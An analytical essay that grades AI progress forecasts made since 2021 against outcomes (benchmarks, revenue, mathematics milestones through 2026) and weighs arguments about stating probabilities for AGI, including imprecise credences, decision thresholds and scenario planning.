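Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but since 2021 people have forecast many smaller steps, such as the best score an AI will get on a certain test by a certain date. Enough of those dates have passed to show how the forecasters did. They mostly underestimated AI's test scores, especially in mathematics. Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were too high in some cases and too low in others.

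### From 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, organized a contest with prizes for predicting how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The best score by then was 50.3%, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so most of it came after that surprise. The institute put 172 questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects like AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and had them try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions, and it published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential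 risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
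| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts were less surprised. The four outcomes weren't independent, because language models were getting better at nearly everything. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts', a likelihood ratio of 65 in the experts' favor. At the other extreme, if an AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores, the chance of all four was the chance of the gold, and the ratio falls to 3.7. So the table is decent evidence that the experts understood AI better, but it might be little stronger than the evidence from a single question.

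The AI results weren't typical of the tournament. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, for example. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

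AI researchers did even worse in a survey from the same summer. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 editions of the big researcher survey, which asked for dates for the same 32 milestones. The 2016 researchers looked well calibrated. Six milestones came earlier than their median date and six later, and the only result outside their 90% range was that AI still hadn't beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. The 2022 researchers gave dates that were too late for all nine milestones AI had reached, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

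AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. In 2022 they predicted that an AI would beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years. They also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to reach a milestone and how soon it did.

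An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. They overestimated growth in computing power and measures of AI publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, so it would be too broad to conclude that people underestimate AI in general.

### The survey that got 2025 mostly right

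AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, with 421 respondents. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
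| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
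| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is a much better record than the one from 2022, but the FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, a year before the date being forecast, the best score had already passed the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement. The two-thirds of respondents who answered afterward probably did so well because they had just seen that they or their colleagues had expected too little progress.

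Among the tests, respondents were furthest off on Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI thinks some didn't extend the existing trend, and others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny. Respondents' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. They argued that companies train hard for this test and like to advertise their results on it. Epoch AI thinks this was true, and it isn't clear why the scores stopped at 81%.

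The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast amounted to 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had based their forecasts on growth of two or three times a year.

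Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

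AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* agrees with Epoch AI that the group's forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The project's own staff, who are known for expecting fast progress, did well, with Jonas Vollmer placing 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. All three did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench.

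### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel did worse. In November and December 2025, it forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One commenter noted that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest. That is a fair point about the size of the jump, but the score still reached the 2030 forecast within a few weeks.

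Benjamin Todd, a member of this panel and co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, graded his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

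Revenue again grew faster than people expected. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project judges to have been too fast overall, put the largest company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may be too high. He did well on the 80% time horizon. Most of the panel expected it to reach about three hours by the end of the year, while he forecast six, which still looked about right in October. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

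The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the researchers' median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that carry $1 million each, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20.

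A median 28 years too late is a bad miss, but the median date doesn't show how unlikely the researchers thought 2026 was. Other forecasters gave probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If that chance is spread evenly over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, 2026 gets 4%. Todd gave 7% to the whole period up to December 2027. People who make many forecasts should expect some events with a 4% chance to happen. This miss looks worse because so many of the surprises in tests and mathematics were in the same direction.

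Cotra's predictions for 2026 are a different sort of test because they concern whole tasks. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She graded them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Easier task (80%) | By mid-August | Harder task (20%) | By mid-August |
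| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play the new game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a very good text adventure with ten hours of play | Not done |
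| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top mathematics or theory journal could publish | Done in spirit |

A well-calibrated forecaster would expect four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December 31. Cotra had about three and one in August, which looks almost perfect. Yet she concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, and she is probably right, because there were more than four months left and some of the tasks had fallen with time to spare. Anthropic's Fable model, for example, finished Pokémon FireRed in June. (The paper is doubtful because several people told Cotra that AI couldn't explain its proofs well enough to write it alone.)

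Her numerical forecasts also show how quickly people can catch up. Five months after Todd's 32%, she guessed that AI would score about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was still too low, but by much less. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon by December was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes, and by early March she thought that was clearly too low as well. In the survey about 2025, she had overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but she still came third.

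### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He thinks you would have done pretty well by reading the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months".

The best-supported finding is that superforecasters tend to expect less AI progress than experts do. This was true of all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. On the institute's later panel, the two groups usually give similar forecasts, but where they disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress. I would guess this is because superforecasters are used to questions where little changes, but nobody has tested that.

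The superforecasters' habit of expecting little change worked well in most of the tournament, where a forecast of no change was hard to beat, but it worked badly on AI. Some superforecasters, however, expected faster progress than the typical expert did. The top quarter expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast.

The accuracy of company leaders is much less certain, because nobody gave them a fixed list of questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August came true, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than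 any human by the end of that year. Four misses out of five can be compatible with being "a little too optimistic", since a count of misses doesn't show how late each one was. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

Todd's rule allows the wait to be up to three times as long as the leader says, which can add years to a longer forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years, so the rule gives a range from early 2027 to early 2031. But the rule comes from claims about the coming months, so it may not hold for claims about years.

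### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. The first is that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given the evidence he had, but the new trend continued. The second is that he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

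His second reason is that he read percentages as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 20%, but he had been thinking of something more like 12%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 40% in roughly a year, and another 38 points would give 78% by the end of 2026. But the odds of solving a problem rose 33-fold, from 1:49 to 2:3, and another 33-fold increase would give 96%. The actual score reached 94% by September, slightly ahead of that pace.

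Measuring progress in odds doesn't make forecasting easy, though. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds rose only about 3.5-fold over the same year, and a forecaster still has to know which tests will improve at similar rates. Anyone who chooses the scale after seeing the results can make nearly any trend look steady.

Many people also relied on past growth rates that no longer held, such as two- or threefold growth in revenue. The panel may have done the same for time horizons, since its forecast matched METR's old seven-month doubling time.

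The researchers surveyed in 2022 seem to have erred for a simpler reason. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, although six years had passed and the questions were the same. Alexander suggests that people partly answer with a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty. If a milestone is reached in 2023, someone who always says "six years" for a hard but possible problem will be one year off if asked in 2016 and five years off if asked in 2022. Some of the researchers also didn't know what AI could already do. That error is the easiest to fix, since a forecaster can look up the current score before predicting the next one.

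In mathematics, Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Extending the test's trend more carefully would not have corrected this belief, because it was about what the test measures.

### Whether to move every date earlier

These misses are weaker evidence for moving AGI forecasts earlier than their number suggests, because many of them are related. Todd's forecasts and the institute's come from the same panel, and Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and Cotra were all grading answers to the same survey about 2025. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems are all mathematics. Most of the misses probably stem from two developments, the general improvement of language models around 2022 and the faster progress since 2024. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy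 to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She doesn't think that AI achieving them early should automatically raise her probability of extreme milestones, like full automation of AI research.

We also haven't learned much about who is right in the long run from people's accuracy on these questions. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. In the survey about 2025, respondents who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Their results therefore can't favor one date over the other, although the AI Futures Project remarks that one could naively infer that AI is on track for 2030 because the group was right about benchmarks and had a median of 2030. People can expect fast progress on tests and still think that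 tests are a poor guide to AGI.

The same problem now affects AI systems that make forecasts. They match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the main task ahead is to find out how this skill declines on other kinds of question.

The tournament's next results, due in 2030, may also do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts were more accurate. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he doesn't, it will barely favor the superforecasters, with a ratio of about 1.1 (99/91).

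A correction learned from one set of forecasts can also easily make the next set less accurate. Someone who had graded the 2016 survey would have found no bias to correct, and so would have had no reason to adjust the 2022 forecasts. Someone who had learned from 2022 to expect twice as much progress as forecasters did might have doubled every rise that the survey forecast for 2025. Starting from the scores after o3, this would have improved the Cybench forecast, raising it from 62% to 89% against a result of 82%. But it would have made the other four benchmark forecasts worse, and pushed the one for SWE-bench Verified above 100%.

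The correction would have added even more error over longer periods. The 1972 poll's median date of 2022 was already too early, and halving the wait would have moved it to 1997.

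## Whether to state a probability when evidence is thin

Nobody can yet check a probability of AGI by 2035 against results, and the evidence behind it is thin. Some people conclude that forecasters shouldn't state one. Others think refusing is worse, because people still have to make decisions that depend on AGI.

### The case against a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody can justify these estimates to a skeptic. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should also ask for evidence when the estimate is about AI.

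An insurer can justify a probability with the accident records of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these don't help predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can also justify a probability, even for something nobody has seen. Scientists can estimate how often catastrophic asteroid impacts happen because they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

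A forecaster without a reference class or a theory can still cite a good record. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records can't settle who is right, because they barely reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts before the first has a 95% chance of a better log score.

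The problem is smaller than that number suggests. If both forecasters answer the same questions, good and bad luck affect them almost equally, and a similar calculation gives about 100,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with less than a 1% chance, about a thousand are enough. But the practical conclusion still holds, because nobody has a record of a thousand resolved questions about AI catastrophes.

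AI milestones are easier to forecast than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of milestones "more achievable and meaningful", and accept that someone who has predicted the dates of past milestones well will probably do so again. Their main worry about forecasting AGI is how to define it. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number, but only because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't think exam results can even be used to predict whether AI will replace workers.

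Their objection also applies only to public policy. In their view, a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An investor or someone choosing a career doesn't owe the public that kind of justification.

A skeptic in a debate on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, argued that guesses about when AGI will arrive have very little value and may be worse than saying nothing. In the skeptic's view, the guesses displace discussion of how AI works, and readers may mistake them for science, as the skeptic thinks many did with *AI 2027*. The skeptic had also given a number, well under a 0.05% chance of AGI within ten years, but only because that seemed necessary to join the discussion.

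### The case for a number

Alexander (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, 2024) defends stating probabilities for one-off events. If experts call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether they mean 5% or something far lower, since people would also call a trip to another galaxy very unlikely. A number removes this ambiguity. Good forecasters also lose accuracy when they have to round their probabilities.

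Narayanan and Kapoor point out that numbers can confuse people too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. But this example arguably supports Alexander's position, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how much her optimism differed from the experts'.

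Forecasters can state a probability without claiming to know much. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If you suspect that another coin is biased but have no idea which way, you should also give heads 50%, although you know far less about that coin. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

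Alexander has also argued that even made-up statistics can beat intuition, because people are bad at combining evidence in their heads. In a well-known puzzle, 1% of women who have a routine mammogram have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Most doctors guess that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of cancer, but the correct answer is 7.8%. A doctor who has forgotten the 1% and makes up 3% instead will calculate about 20%, which is still wrong but much closer. Calculating with made-up numbers helps less with AGI, where forecasters have to guess most of the inputs and nobody is sure of the formula.

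People who decline to state a probability still have to make decisions that depend on it. A company that makes no plans for AGI this decade is acting as if the chance were too low to matter. We can't infer an exact probability from its behavior, but we can work out roughly how low the probability would have to be for that behavior to make sense.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander attacks the argument that nobody has any idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. He says people applied it to AGI dates for years, treating "nobody knows when" as if it meant "not soon". His main target is a similar argument about extinction by the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that extinction is only one of many distant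 possibilities.

Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We wouldn't know what was going to happen, and that wouldn't make us feel safe. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want and give "kill everyone" a 1% chance, but those possibilities needn't be equally likely. Base rates don't settle how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, because they depend on what we compare it with. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times out of a dozen.

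Alexander goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%. Someone totally ignorant about AGI would have to give a 50% chance that it arrives by 2035, 50% that it arrives between 2036 and 2060, and 50% that it arrives later or never, which adds up to 150%. So ignorance alone can't produce a probability for a date. His better argument, in the 2024 essay, is that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, and that a number is the clearest way to sum up what a person knows.

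### What the defense leaves unanswered

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. But they argue that these particular probabilities are unreliable, and that governments need a better justification before acting on them. Alexander is therefore rebutting a claim they don't make when he argues about Mars.

Alexander's best argument for relying on such numbers is the record of Samotsvety, a team of some of the world's top forecasters. If Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, the number is well calibrated, other good forecasters would independently reach a similar one, and it changes sensibly with the news. For AGI, good forecasters disagree by decades, and nobody can check their calibration, only whether they respond to news. Alexander has therefore shown that a probability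 of AGI means something and is worth stating as a summary of someone's opinion, but not that a government should rely on it.

The charge of committing the safe uncertainty fallacy is stronger against the conclusions some skeptics draw. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable rule for a government but has no bearing on how high the risk is.

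The skeptic on the EA Forum put the chance well under 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is harder to defend. Another participant replied that if nobody can predict technology even five years ahead, nobody should be so confident that AGI isn't near.

### Giving a range of probabilities

A forecaster who thinks the evidence can't support "15%" can say "somewhere from 8% to 30%". Philosophers call this range an imprecise credence. It differs from uncertainty about the date. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040 is unsure when it will arrive, but gives an exact probability for its arrival by each of those years. If their credence were imprecise, they would give a range for 2030 itself.

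The philosopher James Joyce argues that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and not just a concession to people's limited ability to calculate. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes Joyce and disagrees, but gives an example that makes the view attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why the probability that the next object will be toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would have the same difficulty. Joyce would presumably also disagree with Alexander about the coins, and give 50% for the fair coin and a range for the one with an unknown bias.

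A person updates a range by updating every probability in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 turns 8–30% into 21–56%. A range of 0–100% stays at 0–100% whatever the evidence, so a person has to rule out the extremes before they can learn from evidence.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that imprecise credences allow people to make foolish choices. Elga's example is about rain, but it works just as well with AGI. Suppose someone's credence in AGI by 2035 is 10–80%, and they care only about money. They know that they will be offered Bet A and then, immediately afterward, Bet B:

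| | If AGI arrives by 2035 | If it doesn't | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

If the probability of AGI is *p*, the expected value of Bet A is 15 − 25*p* dollars, so it is worth taking when *p* is below 60%. The expected value of Bet B is 25*p* − 10 dollars, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 40%. At least one bet is worth taking at any single probability, so nobody with a precise credence would refuse both. But Bet A is bad at some probabilities in the range of 10–80%, and Bet B is bad at others, so it seems natural to say that this person may refuse either one. If they refuse both, they miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

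Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives would be worth exactly $45 to them, which brings back the precision they wanted to avoid. They could narrow their range to 60–80% after refusing Bet A, which would lead them to take Bet B, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about AI. They could also plan to take Bet B whenever they refuse Bet A. Elga objects that once Bet A is gone, Bet B has the same possible payoffs as if Bet A had never been offered, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

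Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against one rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value within the range is highest. Under this rule, someone who has taken Bet A will then take Bet B, because together they guarantee $5, while Bet A alone could have an expected value of −$5. Someone who has refused Bet A will also refuse Bet B and get nothing, so a person who thinks ahead will take both. However, following the same rule sometimes means paying to avoid relevant information, which also seems foolish.

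In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. That seems right in practice, since anyone who looks at the two bets together can see that taking both is better than refusing both.

Another disadvantage of ranges, which probably matters more for AI forecasts, is that they are harder to score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. The log score rewards forecasters for stating their real credence when it is a single number, but no rule can do quite the same for ranges. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by publishing a best guess with the range, so that people can score the guess.

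### When the exact probability doesn't matter

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities of unique or rare events can be useful for policy. (Hickman works for Metaculus, which publishes such probabilities.) How useful they are depends on how precise they must be for the decision at hand.

Suppose that AGI by 2035 would cause some organization a loss of 20, and that a precaution costing 1 would prevent it. If the probability of AGI by then is *p*, the expected loss without the precaution is 20*p*. The precaution is worth taking if 20*p* is more than 1, which means if *p* is above 5%:

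| Chance of AGI by 2035 | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected gain from taking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 |
| 8% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 6 | 5 |

If the organization's range is 8–30%, it should take the precaution, and its staff don't need to argue about where in the range the true probability lies. If the range is 1–30%, the precaution could be wasteful or well worth taking.

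The rule that Elga's argument did not refute also recommends the precaution here, because the worst expected loss is 6 without it and 1 with it. But that rule can be too cautious. With a range of 0.01–6%, it would still recommend the precaution, even though the precaution could then gain at most 0.2 and might waste nearly its whole cost.

It may be better to look for more evidence. Suppose the organization considers 1% and 30% equally plausible, and a study could reveal which is right. Without the study, it would take the precaution and pay 1. With the study, it would pay 1 half the time and have an expected loss of 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.6. The study is therefore worth up to 0.4. If the range were 8–30%, the study would be worth nothing, because no result would change the decision.

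The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If it succeeds only half the time, it prevents an expected loss of 10*p* and the threshold rises to 10%. A range of 8–30% then includes the threshold, so it no longer determines whether the precaution is worth taking.

Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If a $1 precaution would avert a $1 million loss, it is worth taking at any probability above one in a million, and nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below that. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent as part of the loss, so even a minute probability seems to justify drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this reasoning and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

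### Planning for several futures

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues advised officials to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact estimates to plan around. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for AGI the same way, including for an early arrival. They consider specific dates a weak signal and trends in computing power and investment much more robust ones.

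Sarma and colleagues would first prioritize work that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems. They would base safety measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, including systems not yet released. Help for workers can mostly wait until AI visibly affects jobs, but governments need to set up the programs beforehand. They acknowledge that preparing too early also has drawbacks. Hasty regulation can favor large companies over small ones, and people can use the danger of being unprepared to justify almost any amount of spending.

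They also recommend choosing in advance what should trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against tying a fixed response to these triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. People can also disagree about whether AI has reached a trigger. Greenblatt found that AI can handle much longer software tasks when the results are easy to check, so whether AI has met the software trigger may depend on whether such projects count.

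Scenarios don't remove the need for probabilities. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan and not for an alien landing, so they must have judged the crisis far more likely. Their budgets are also limited, so money they spend on one scenario isn't available for another.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that scenario planning could be worse than forecasting, because it may rely more heavily on knowing the shape of future events. But Sempere also describes many obstacles to forecasting AI, including feedback that comes too slowly to learn from and can be misleading. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one (0.98¹⁰). Someone who said 0% every year would then have a better record than someone who correctly said 2%.

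Precise questions are also hard to write. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Even "what share of work has AI automated?" is difficult, because a company may design a new kind of restaurant that is easy to automate instead of automating an existing one. Some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, are answered too late to be useful. Others give forecasters bad incentives, because a prize for correctly predicting that AI will bring unimaginable wealth would hardly matter once that wealth arrived. A high estimate of some risk may also look wrong afterward if it leads people to prevent the harm.

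Many forecasting questions about AI have little to do with any decision. One on Metaculus was about how many papers on language processing would appear on a research website by 2030. Sempere suggests asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, though such questions are harder to settle. Sarma and colleagues note that an official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would change under different investment policies.

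Sempere also suspects that forecasters of AI haven't thought of what will happen. Bayes' rule only moves probability between possibilities that somebody has listed, and many people who thought hard about AI failed to foresee language models. Planners can allow for this by leaving some probability for "something else". Suppose they give 80% to three scenarios together and 20% to something else. Then an event occurs that had a 5% chance under each scenario and, they guess, a 50% chance otherwise. The probability that all three scenarios are wrong rises from 20% to 71%. If they had left nothing for other possibilities, it would have stayed at zero.
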